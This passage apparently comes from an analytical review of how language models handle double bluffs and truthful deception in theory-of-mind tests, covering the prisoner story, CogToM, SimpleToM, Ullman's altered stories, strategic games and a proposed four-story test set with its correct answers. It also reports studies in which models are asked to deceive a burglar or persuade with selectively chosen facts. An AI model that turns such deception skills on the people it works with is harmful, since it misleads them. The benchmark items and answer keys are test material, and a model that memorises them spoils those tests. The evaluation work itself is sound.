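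Rewriting the stories made almost no difference to the scores of the larger instruction-tuned models but sharply lowered those of the smaller ones. The published graphs show this result averaged over all seven types of story, so a failure on a rewritten double bluff would be hard to see. A model that failed only to explain the completely new double bluff would lose two of the 21 points available for the new scenarios, or about 10 percentage points. Slightly better results on other stories could offset much of that drop.

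### The question that four models struggled with

In 2024, Li and colleagues gave the Strange Stories to nine models and asked only why the character made the remark. Most answers earned full marks, but ChatGPT, Llama3-8b, Mistral-7b and Mixtral-8x7b struggled with the double bluff story.

Li and colleagues don't give a separate score for the double bluff, but their totals limit what it could be. The test probably had seven stories. Two model raters marked each one from 0 to 2 and their marks were averaged, so the maximum would be 14 points. On that basis, ChatGPT and Mistral-7b, which each scored 89.5 per cent, lost 1.5 points, and Llama3-8b and Mixtral-8x7b, which each scored 85.5 per cent, lost two.

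ChatGPT and Mistral-7b earned at least half a point out of two on the double bluff, even if they lost no points on any other story. Llama3-8b and Mixtral-8x7b must also have earned at least half a point. They could have earned nothing only if both raters gave them 0 on the double bluff and full marks on the other six stories. The raters would then have agreed about every answer, but their agreement was only 85.71 per cent for each of these two models.

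All four models therefore scored at least 25 per cent on the double bluff. If struggling with it means they lost marks there, they scored at most 75 per cent. The totals don't give a narrower range, because the models may have lost some marks on other stories.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama3-8b and Mixtral-8x7b struggled with the double bluff, while Llama3-70b and Mixtral-8x22b got full marks on the whole test. GPT-4 also got full marks, but it and Llama3-70b rated the answers, including their own. Mixtral-8x22b's perfect score is more convincing because it wasn't a rater.

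One story is too little evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the four models have a general difficulty with complex second-order reasoning about other minds, since the models may have had trouble with some detail of the story's wording. The comparison within families better supports a narrower conclusion, that larger models were more likely to explain this double bluff.

### Reasoning models

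De Haan and colleagues published their results in January 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. The same four models appear in de Haan (2025), *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, a bachelor's thesis dated 27 August 2025, so all four were at least 15 months old by December 2026.

The researchers tested Claude with and without reasoning because it was the only model whose reasoning they could turn off completely. They set the randomness of the answers to zero where possible. The table shows the results, with scores converted into points in the last two columns.

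| Model | Lie, pretence, joke, white lie, misunderstanding | Sarcasm | Double bluff | Double-bluff points (of 6) | Total points (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 42 |
| Grok-3-mini | 1.00 each | 0.83 | 1.00 | 6 | 41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 each | 1.00 | 0.83 | 5 | 41 |
| Claude with reasoning | 1.00 each | 0.83 | 0.83 | 5 | 40 |
| Claude without reasoning | 1.00 each | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4 | 40 |

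De Haan and colleagues don't state how many stories of each type they used, but the scores suggest three. Claude and Grok-3-mini each lost one point for a partial error on the same sarcasm story, and their sarcasm scores fell from 1.00 to 0.83. That is a loss of one sixth, so each type must be worth six points, which makes three stories at two points each. Van Duijn and colleagues also had three versions of each story, and de Haan and colleagues mention three versions of the Sally-Anne tests they took from the same set.

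No model lost a point on a lie or a white lie, and three of the five rows show a loss on the double bluff. This is consistent with double bluffs being harder, but those losses total only four points.

Claude scored 40 out of 42 both with and without reasoning. De Haan and colleagues therefore write that it did equally well either way, and suggest that the stories are too straightforward for reasoning to matter much. But with reasoning, Claude lost one point on sarcasm and one on the double bluff, while without reasoning it lost both points on the double bluff. The equal totals therefore don't show that reasoning makes no difference on double bluffs, though a one-point difference is far too small to show that it helps.

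GPT-5's perfect score isn't strictly comparable with the scores of 0.83 for Claude and R1. GPT-5 often didn't show most of its reasoning, so the researchers marked an explanation it gave after its answer. Such an explanation is likely to be tidier than displayed reasoning and may leave out doubts.

### The shed and the tree

De Haan and colleagues trace the double-bluff errors of R1 and both versions of Claude to one story. In the story, a hide-and-seek player, whom the narrator describes as very smart, doesn't want to be found right away and can choose between a tree and a shed. The shed would hide the player better, but the player thinks it is the obvious choice, and then hides there anyway.

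The expected explanation is a double bluff, in which the hider chooses the shed expecting the seeker to dismiss it as too obvious. The models raised this explanation but rejected it. They answered that the hider mainly wanted to avoid being found immediately, and that the shed's better cover was reason enough to choose it.

If the three models lost points only on this story, R1 and Claude with reasoning each scored one out of two on it, and Claude without reasoning scored zero. But all three preferred the same explanation. R1 and Claude with reasoning may have earned the point only because they displayed their reasoning, so the rater could see more of how they had considered a double bluff.

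There is a good case for calling the models' answer an error. On their reading, it doesn't matter that the hider is very smart or that the shed is the obvious choice. A writer who includes both details in such a short story probably expects the reader to use them. The hider also has a reason to avoid the shed, since a seeker will probably check an obvious place early, and good cover may not help much once the seeker is inside. A double bluff would explain why the hider chooses the shed anyway.

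But a smart hider could also choose the shed without bluffing. Suppose the seeker has time to check only one place before the hider has lasted long enough. A seeker who checks the tree always finds a hider there, but one who checks the shed finds a hider there only half the time, because the shed has better cover. If the seeker checks the shed with probability q, hiding in the shed fails with probability q/2, and hiding at the tree fails with probability 1 − q. The shed is safer whenever q is below two thirds.

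If q is 0.6, the seeker is more likely to look in the shed than at the tree, as should be true of an obvious hiding place. But the hider would be found only 30 per cent of the time in the shed, compared with 40 per cent at the tree, so choosing the shed requires no bluff. If q is 0.9, the hider would be found 45 per cent of the time in the shed and 10 per cent at the tree, so good cover alone would no longer justify the choice. The hider would need some reason to think the seeker would avoid the shed, such as expecting the seeker to rule it out as too obvious.

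The two explanations therefore depend on different beliefs about the seeker. A double bluffer expects the seeker to avoid the shed because it is obvious. A hider who relies on cover can prefer the shed even if they expect the seeker to try it first. The story, as de Haan and colleagues describe it, doesn't show which the hider expects. The hider could also have both reasons for choosing the shed.

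The double bluff is probably the better explanation, because it uses the details about intelligence and obviousness. But the models' answer is reasonable, and de Haan and colleagues accept that it makes some logical sense. It is much better than saying that the prisoner told the truth because he was frightened, and it seems to deserve half marks rather than zero.

Happé's prisoner story is a better test because it has no such alternative. Telling the captors where the tanks are brings the prisoner no benefit unless they disbelieve him, whereas the shed would be a good place to hide even if the seeker never thought about the hider's plans. Giving the tree and the shed equally good cover would remove this ambiguity. If Claude and R1 then chose the double bluff, their original answers would look like a reasonable response to an ambiguous story. If they still overlooked it, or invented another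 advantage for the shed, they would seem to have a real weakness. Asking where the hider expects the seeker to look first would also help distinguish the two explanations.

The models made similar choices in the sarcasm story. A boy is cleaning a kitchen when a bag of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts. His father comes in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had seen only the clean part of the room. This reading is harder to defend than the answer about the shed, because the father would have to overlook a large mess.

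De Haan and colleagues suggest that being able to picture the scene would help with both stories. This is plausible for the kitchen story, where a reader who imagines the flour will realise that the father must have noticed it. It is less convincing for the shed story, where picturing the two hiding places might only draw attention to the shed's better cover and so make the models' answer more attractive.

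### Is hiding in a shed truthful deception?

In de Haan and colleagues' account of the hide-and-seek story, the hider does the obvious thing, hoping the seeker will expect something cleverer, like the woman who leaves her jewellery in a bowl on the kitchen table. This is a double bluff, but it isn't truthful deception, because that requires the speaker to say something he or she believes, and the hider doesn't tell the seeker anything.

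The full story may include a remark that the summary leaves out, since De Haan and colleagues usually asked first whether a character's claim was true and then why the character made it. If the hider told the seeker "I'll be in the shed" and then hid there, the story would test truthful deception after all. But if the hider said this only to a friend, or said nothing, the seeker would have no true statement to disbelieve.

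This affects what the scores mean, because a reader of the prisoner story has to see why someone would use a true statement to mislead, while a reader of the hide-and-seek story, as summarised, only has to see why someone would choose an obvious place. Both require thinking about what an opponent will expect, but a model could understand the hider's choice and still assume that anyone who tells the truth is being honest. A model could also prefer the shed's cover as an explanation for the hider's choice and still understand why the prisoner told the truth.

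Without this story, the models' scores differ very little. If it accounts for all the lost double-bluff points, every model, including Claude without reasoning, got full marks on the other two stories. At least one of those two probably involves a true statement, since Li and colleagues say that the double bluff they took from the same set does.

GPT-5's score of 1.00 is encouraging, but full marks on two stories aren't strong evidence that it understands truthful deception in general. For the same reason, the scores of 0.83 and 0.67 shouldn't be read as evidence that Claude and R1 fail to understand it.

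These scores also don't show that models improved on double bluffs between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4 had already scored close to full marks on van Duijn and colleagues' three double bluffs, leaving almost no room for improvement. If the hide-and-seek story was one of those three, GPT-4 may have given the expected explanation where Claude and R1 didn't. But the two studies used different scales, and a point for the truth question would have raised GPT-4's score.

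### Double bluffs as multiple choice

*CogToM*, a benchmark from January 2026, has many more double bluffs. Its double-bluff task has 206 questions, two for each of 103 stories. The whole benchmark contains 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, divided among 46 tasks.

The researchers tested 22 models dating from July 2023 to late 2025, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, several versions of Llama and Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi K2. Across all 46 tasks, the Llama-2 models scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80 per cent. Double bluffs make up only 2.4 per cent of the questions, so they have little effect on these totals.

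*CogToM* includes the double bluff in a group of six tasks about beliefs, on which the models' scores varied widely. Of these, the researchers single out second-order false beliefs and stories with unexpected outcomes as harder than first-order false beliefs. They show accuracy on double bluffs only in graphs. Readers would need to interpret even an exact figure with care, because the two questions about each story test different things.

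In the benchmark's version of the prisoner story, the first question is why the captors search the mountains after the prisoner has said that the tanks are in the sea. At this point the reader doesn't know whether he lied. The correct answer is that the captors expect a lie. That answer would also be correct if the tanks were in the mountains and the prisoner had told an ordinary lie, so this question doesn't test understanding of a double bluff.

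This version does require one inference that Happé's doesn't. Happé's narrator explains that the captors are certain the prisoner will lie, whereas here the reader has to infer this from where the captors go. But the reader can do so without thinking about the prisoner's plan.

Only the second question, which asks why the prisoner told the truth, tests the double bluff. A model that answered every first question correctly and guessed on every second one would average 62.5 per cent. If it instead got half of the second questions right, it would average 75 per cent while explaining only half of the double bluffs. Separate scores for the two questions would show how often a model explains the double bluff.

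The second question is also flawed, because the option that a truthful answer would benefit the prisoner is partly right. It only leaves out how the truth would help him. Under White and colleagues' scoring guide, a similar open answer would get one point out of two. In *CogToM*, a model that chooses this option gets no points, the same as one that answers that he was talking nonsense.

The option about benefit may be intended to describe a different motive, perhaps that the prisoner hopes his captors will reward him for betraying his army. In that case it would be clearly wrong, since he expects them not to believe him. The researchers wrote the questions in Chinese, translated them by machine and had people check the translation, so the intended meaning may be clearer in the original. "He hoped that his captors would reward him for the truth" would be a better distractor, because it would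 attract readers who thought the prisoner was sincere and would not be partly correct.

This ambiguity doesn't seem to have confused people. Two human annotators answered each question, and they agreed on every double-bluff question. They also chose the same answers as GPT-5.1, which had generated most of the stories, and they reported no problems with the questions. By comparison, annotators agreed on only 72 per cent of the questions about second-order false beliefs.

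The annotators' agreement is less impressive because they were first trained with task descriptions and example questions. The published example for the double bluff gives the correct options and explains them, so someone who had studied it would know to choose the option about disbelief. The annotators' results therefore show that the questions have consistent answers, but not how well people would do without preparation.

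The prompts gave the models no worked examples and told them to reply with only the letter of an option, without explaining or reasoning. This makes the results easy to score, but GPT-5.1 and the other recent models couldn't write out intermediate steps, so their scores don't show what they could do with visible reasoning. De Haan and colleagues compared Claude with and without reasoning, but on only three double bluffs. Running the 103 second questions from *CogToM* on the same model in both ways would show the effect of reasoning much more clearly.

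### The age of the tested models

The newest models in *CogToM* were about a year old by December 2026, and those that de Haan and colleagues tested were older. Neither study can show how well the best current models explain double bluffs. The older models already scored near the maximum on the small sets of stories, so repeating those tests on newer models would probably reveal little.

*Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, a study from March 2026, used open why-questions, which avoid the hints in multiple-choice answers. But its stories about minds come from White and colleagues' set, so only the score for the prisoner story would be relevant to double bluffs. A better test would use more double-bluff stories and ask open questions about them. In every story, the speaker would say something true and have no good reason to do so other than the bluff.

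## Whether models recall the answer or work it out

GPT-4 and GPT-5 have both got full marks, or close to it, for explaining double bluffs. To conclude that they worked out what the characters believe, one has to accept three premises:

1. The model did not take the explanation from its training text.
2. The wording of the story did not give the explanation away.
3. No simpler rule leads to the same explanation.

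If one of these fails, the answer is still right but is no longer good evidence of how the model reached it. It also isn't evidence that the model lacks understanding, since a person who remembers the prisoner story may understand it too.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that some people who credit a model with a theory of mind mean that it gives the answers people give, while others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a red mark on its own forehead after seeing its reflection. A robot built to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

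A right answer is weak evidence that a model reasons about beliefs if a model repeating a memorised explanation would probably get it right too. Suppose a reasoning model explains the published prisoner story correctly 95 per cent of the time and a memorising model does so 90 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of model seemed equally likely beforehand, a right answer raises the probability that the model is reasoning from 50 to about 51 per cent. An altered story for which the memorised explanation is wrong is a better test. If the reasoning model gets it right 90 per cent of the time and the memorising model 10 per cent, a right answer raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent.

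### Whether the model has seen the answer

The first premise is hard to defend for the prisoner story, which Happé published in 1994 and Hao and Liu reprint word for word in a paper available in full online. Mukherjee and Chang reprint the scoring guide, so a model's training text could contain both the question and the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still treats memorised wording as a possible explanation for GPT-4's results on older theory-of-mind tests.

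Nobody seems to have checked whether a particular model has memorised the prisoner story, although methods exist. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark about characters who change their beliefs after new sensory evidence, checks the older stories it builds on in two ways. It names the source test and asks the model for an example with its answer, and it gives the model the first sentence of a story and asks for the next. A model that continued the prisoner story's opening with tanks, the sea and the mountains would almost certainly have seen it before. If it couldn't, it might still have learned the explanation, because a model may recognise a text that it can't reproduce.

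Another method is to search the training text. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a search of four public collections, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from newly written test scenarios. The phrases were rare or absent, while "theory of mind", included as a comparison, appeared more than 178,000 times in the largest collection. Searching for a sentence from Happé's story in the same way would take little effort, but it couldn't establish whether GPT-5 or Claude was trained on the story, because their developers don't publish their training text.

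Memorisation is common enough on other tests to take seriously. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looks for it in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. Six leading models showed signs of having memorised an average of 72.5 per cent of the sampled questions. Most also became less accurate when the researchers reworded the questions, and in law and ethics indirect wording lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points. MMLU tests knowledge, so these figures don't apply to story tests, but they show that a high score on a published test can depend partly on its published wording.

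New names and settings, such as those in van Duijn and colleagues' rewritten stories, rule out word-for-word recall. A model could still be applying the template that anyone who tells a distrustful enemy the truth must be counting on disbelief. There is no sharp line between a template and understanding, because a template flexible enough to handle every relevant change would amount to a kind of understanding. The practical test is to change a decisive fact and see whether the model's explanation changes too.

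Even altered stories lose their value as tests once they are public. A company can update a closed model on examples it failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". The model then passes those examples because it has learned the answers, without any change in its method. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models with openly available weights that stay fixed. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude, which have the best-known results on double bluffs, don't meet that condition.

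### What the wording gives away

Happé's narrator supplies most of the explanation by stating that the captors know the prisoner "will certainly lie" and that he "will not let them find his tanks". A reader can combine these two facts to answer, "They will think he is lying and look by the sea." This answer earns both points under White and colleagues' guide, although the reader hasn't had to infer that the prisoner knows his captors expect a lie.

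The narrator also describes the prisoner as very clever. Hu and colleagues discuss a similar hint in a false-belief story about a hard drive whose label is, "confusingly", wrong. That word leads readers to expect a confused character, even though the character's boss has told her to ignore the label. "Very clever" may likewise lead readers to expect a trick. People use this hint too, and reasonably, because a clever prisoner is more likely to foresee that his captors will distrust him. But a reader can also infer a trick from the word "clever" without considering what anyone foresees.

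Bujka and colleagues tested how much models depend on such hints. They took 34 stories, including the eight mental-state stories of White and colleagues, and used nine versions of each: the original, four with progressively fewer useful cues, and four with progressively more irrelevant detail. The question was the same in every version. Five models answered every version five times, and 30 Hungarian university students with advanced English each read one version of each story. A person scored every answer from 0 to 2.

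On the original stories, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 did about as well as the students, while GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3 did worse. In the versions with the fewest cues, scores dropped significantly for Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3, but not for the students or the two GPT models. Irrelevant detail did not significantly affect the scores of the students or any model.

Gemma 2 matched the students on the original test but fell behind them when the cues were removed, so it had been relying on cues that the students didn't need.

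Bujka and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's steady scores as preliminary support for an ability like theory of mind. But a model that remembered the published explanations would also score steadily, because a shortened version of a well-known story may still be recognisable and has the same correct answer. GPT-3.5 is a further reason for caution, since its scores didn't fall significantly either, even though it explained the stories less well than the students.

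The results also combine very different stories. Besides the eight about people's minds, there were eight about animals, six about invented animals and twelve about physical events. Only one of the 34, the prisoner story, was a strict double bluff. A model whose score on that story fell from two to zero would lose only 0.06 points from its average. Scoring the story separately, first without mentioning the captors' certainty and then without mentioning the prisoner's cleverness, would show which hint a model needs.

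### Small changes that broke false-belief answers

The best evidence that models sometimes follow a simple rule comes from false-belief stories. Early in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 handled them about as well as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes the label. In another, a version of the Sally-Anne task, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out, so John will look for it in the basket.

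In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a fact in each story so that the usual answer became wrong. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to that answer. The last column shows how four reasoning models did in 2025 on new stories that de Haan and colleagues wrote around the same changes.

| What changes | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer | Reasoning models: share of marks lost |
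|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 6% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 19% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 6% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 13% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 88% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 100% |
| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97% | 0% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | No score given |

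GPT-3.5 seems to have learned that characters in such stories believe the label or look for an object in its old place. It applied this even to Mark, who had moved the cat himself. Some of its answers were also fragile. An accidental double space before one sentence changed its answer about what Sam loved eating from popcorn to chocolate. Ullman argues that researchers shouldn't average failures like these with the successes, because a few failures can show that a model has not learned the general method.

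*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with more stories and newer models. GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent of the ordinary questions about moved objects right. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object sat on top of them, so that the familiar answer no longer applied. An older model, davinci-002, did worse than GPT-4 on the ordinary questions but scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on those two changes.

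Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason. People seldom write down the obvious, and a character who is simply right makes a dull story, so training text may lead models to expect surprising outcomes. The same expectation could help a model with the prisoner story, because a trick makes a better story than a confession. The model could then favour the double bluff without tracking the beliefs that make it a double bluff.

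But a failure on an altered story can have other causes. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added one missing step at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers with false labels. GPT-4 was initially correct about 20 per cent of the time. Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the score to 36 or 40 per cent, depending on whether she looked before or after reading the label. Adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90 per cent.

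That last sentence nearly gives the answer away. But GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent when the character recognised what the label said, and 56 per cent when she "visualizes" the contents, so neither the extra sentence nor the mention of a mental act explains the whole improvement. GPT-4 could apparently work out what a character would believe from what she knew, but had trouble inferring that a character who looked at something would know what it was.

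The reasoning models handled most of Ullman's changes well but did poorly on two. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the second, Adu leaves the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. GPT-5 earned half marks on the aquarium story, and every other model scored zero on both. GPT-5 had explained all of de Haan and colleagues' Strange Stories perfectly.

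In its displayed reasoning on the suitcase story, Claude went through the events correctly, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues don't think this kind of recognition explains the models' results in general, since it wouldn't account for their progress on other tests. They argue that both changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the room. That may be why Claude missed the difference, but the label still matters, because the standard answer to a false belief task doesn't take into account the one fact that had changed.

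The suitcase story is a less decisive test than Ullman's original, in which John looks around the room before the question is asked. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, and their story ends just after Adu walks in, with the remark that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could therefore reasonably think the question is about his first thought. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, people also often gave the old location in similar stories, though Hu and colleagues point out that models did significantly worse than people.

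A model can evidently give a first answer based on a familiar pattern even when it is able to work out a better one. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, and called this a classic example of outside information influencing belief. When the researchers asked only "Why?", Claude reversed itself and explained that Jake had packed the box and knew the label was false. With reasoning turned on, it got this story right the first time. Excluding the aquarium and suitcase stories, Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 70 per cent without it.

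### Four prisoners

The prisoner story needs changes of the same kind, ones that alter the right explanation. The following set is an illustration. It varies two facts, whether the captors expect a lie and whether the prisoner thinks they do. All four stories share this text:

> A captured soldier's army has hidden its tanks in the mountains. His captors know the tanks are either there or by the sea, and they have time to search only one place. The soldier is very clever. He may want to save the tanks or help his captors, and he will give whichever answer he expects to send them where he wants them to go.

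The next sentence is either "The captors are sure that he will lie" or "The captors are sure that he will tell the truth." The one after it gives what the soldier thinks they expect, and he may be wrong. He then tells them that the tanks are in the mountains.

In Happé's story, the prisoner is determined to save the tanks, but that detail has to be removed. If it stayed, a prisoner who thought his captors trusted him would have no reason to tell them the truth, and half of the set would make no sense.

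| Story | Do the captors expect a lie? | Does he think they do? | What his true answer means | Where they search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A double bluff that works | By the sea |
| B | Yes | No | He tries to give the tanks away, but they don't believe him | By the sea |
| C | No | Yes | A double bluff that fails | In the mountains |
| D | No | No | He gives the tanks away | In the mountains |

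For each story, the reader says where the prisoner wants his captors to search and where they will search. The first answer depends only on what he thinks they expect, and the second only on what they really expect. The tanks survive in both stories, but in story B he was trying to reveal where they were.

Someone who relies on the rule "enemies lie" will assume that the captors disbelieve the prisoner and search by the sea, which is wrong in C and D. Someone who relies on "clever means trick" will conclude that the prisoner wants them to go to the sea, which is wrong in B and D. A reader who uses both rules gets both questions right in A, one in each of B and C, and none in D. Story A is essentially Happé's story, so the published test can't detect the use of either rule. A model that has memorised the published explanation would make the same mistakes as a reader who uses both rules.

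A more sophisticated shortcut is to assume that the prisoner knows what his captors really expect. This gives the wrong aim only in B and C, where he is mistaken about them, so a reader who uses it still gets six of the eight answers right. Models sometimes confuse two characters' knowledge in this way, as Grok-3-mini did in one of de Haan and colleagues' second-order Sally-Anne stories. Scorers should therefore give credit for the set only if all eight answers are right, which someone guessing would manage once in 256 attempts on average.

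The test should also include a why-question, since a model could answer the other two questions from the stated beliefs without being able to explain the prisoner's choice. The answer "because they wouldn't believe him" would fit A, but in C it would need to say that he only thought they wouldn't.

A wrong answer might still come from losing track of the text, so the reader should also report what the captors expect and what the prisoner thinks they expect. If a model gets those facts right but the prisoner's aim wrong, it has failed to connect his belief with his choice. Researchers could then follow Pi and colleagues by adding the missing step, that he expects the captors to search by the sea, and checking whether the answer improves. People should take the test too, because some will probably miss that the prisoner is mistaken in B and C.

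These stories state every belief outright, which makes them fair but rather easy. In a harder version of C, the prisoner could overhear a guard complain that captured soldiers always lie, while the commander finds a letter describing this soldier as incapable of lying. The reader would have to work out what each of them believes from who had heard or read what.

No published study seems to have run a set like this on language models. Shapira and colleagues used the closest method. They took a collection of stories in which the character's belief was always false and added stories in which it was true. A model that passed all four prisoner stories might still be unable to choose the right answer in the prisoner's place. Sohail and colleagues use games to test something closer to that ability.

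Anyone who runs the set should keep some versions unpublished. Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder, since newer models could train on the altered stories in the paper. De Haan and colleagues had to write new stories for that reason.

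## Whether the understanding carries over to other tasks and other misleading truths

Explaining the prisoner's answer in Happé's story is in one way easier than choosing it, because the reader already knows the answer and only has to find the reason for it. A model that understood double bluffs should be able to do both. It should also recognise when other speakers use the truth to deceive.

### From beliefs to predictions

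A model can correctly identify what someone believes and still predict the wrong action. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is aware of the mould, and the second is whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and must judge whether that was reasonable.

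Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. GPT-5 appears in a later version of the paper.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
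| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Three of these models did worse than chance on the last question. They tended to call the purchase unreasonable, as if Mary had known about the mould. They may have taken "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, given the mould", but that wouldn't explain their mistakes about what she would do.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o's reasoning covered the danger at length but left out that the neighbour couldn't see the snake, and its answer was that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

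Reminding the model of its own answer to the first question, by including it in the prompt, helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on predicting the action and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judging it. GPT-4o improved to 82.8 per cent on prediction but only 42.2 per cent on judgement.

In Happé's prisoner story, the narrator states that the captors are certain the prisoner will lie. A model could therefore explain the prisoner's answer well and still overlook a hearer's distrust when it isn't stated.

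### What to tell a burglar

Recognising a suitable remark and producing one are also different skills. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared them on three language tasks. Many models were much better at judging whether a remark was appropriate than at producing one that was, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict success in producing it.

*Understanding Large Language Models* describes the closest test for deception, which Hagendorff published in 2024. A burglar asks where an expensive item is, and the model has to suggest what to do. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to a different room, while an older GPT-3 model failed even at this.

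In a harder version, someone has tipped the burglar off, so he will assume the opposite of what he hears. The model is now in the prisoner's position, and its best reply is to name the real room. The University of Stuttgart's *Will a language model tell me when I’m being lied to?* reports that the two GPT models tested could deceive a trusting burglar with a lie, but neither consistently deceived the suspicious one with the truth.

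These 2023 results are a poor guide to current models. Hagendorff also found that step-by-step prompting made some models deceive more, as *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) notes, so reasoning models may well do better.

A correct reply to the suspicious burglar is weak evidence of understanding by itself, because a model that always told the truth would give it too. Scorers should give credit only to a model that lies to the trusting burglar and tells the truth to the suspicious one. A model that always lied or always told the truth would then get no credit, and one that chose at random between the two rooms would get credit a quarter of the time.

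### Opponents who look ahead

Sohail and colleagues tested models in two games against programs that try to anticipate the player's moves. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when there is an inspection and shirking when there isn't. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program with second-order beliefs, which took into account what the employee expected it to do.

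For comparison, 67 people played the same game. Some models also played with an added instruction to predict the employer's choice first.

| Player | Average payoff per round | Rounds worked | Rounds in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 33.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | 46.6% | 69.6% |
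| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | 39.6% | 39.3% |

Without any special instruction, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds, which made it easy to catch, but it reached the human level when it predicted first.

That improvement is hard to interpret because, according to a caption in the paper, the model's prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If the researchers' procedure made that selection, GPT-4.1 only had to predict what the employer would do and did not have to take the step from a belief to an action, where models did poorly in *SimpleToM*.

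The gains also did not depend on good forecasts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the employer's choices significantly worse than chance, yet its payoff rose by more than half. Varying its own choices probably helped regardless of its predictions, because an employer can easily counter an employee who nearly always shirks.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with three letters replacing the usual names so that models couldn't rely on associations with the words. Of the three opponents, the simplest did not reason about the player's beliefs, and the most advanced took into account what the player expected it to do. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one.

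Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat the human average against all three opponents. GPT-5's average score per round rose by 0.057 points with each step up in the opponent's sophistication, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. Predicting first halved DeepSeek's decline but did not significantly change its overall score.

The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat. People had three seconds to choose, and the models' prompts included the history of previous choices. Each opponent also reasoned at a fixed level, so a player who worked out its rule could keep exploiting it, while a human opponent might notice and change strategy.

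In both games, the best move changes once the opponent has foreseen it, which is the same regress that makes double bluffs hard. GPT-5's results are good evidence that it could choose its own moves by reasoning about what its opponent would foresee, or by some other method that works equally well.

But nobody asserts anything in either game, so a player never has to understand that a true statement can create a false belief. The games also give feedback after every round, so a player can learn which moves work. The prisoner gets only one chance and has to rely on what he knows about his captors. Sutter's sender-receiver game would be a closer test if the model played the sender against receivers with different levels of distrust.

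### Misleading truths, told and judged

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A from three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the facts and at first prefers C. It would choose B if it learned all the facts, but A if it learned only two particular ones. The persuader therefore has to tell it those two facts and withhold the others.

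This is close to a misleading truth, because the facts are accurate but lead the target to a choice it would reject if it knew the rest. In the first experiment, the target was a program that accepted everything it was told and changed its choice only when the facts made another proposal better by its own values.

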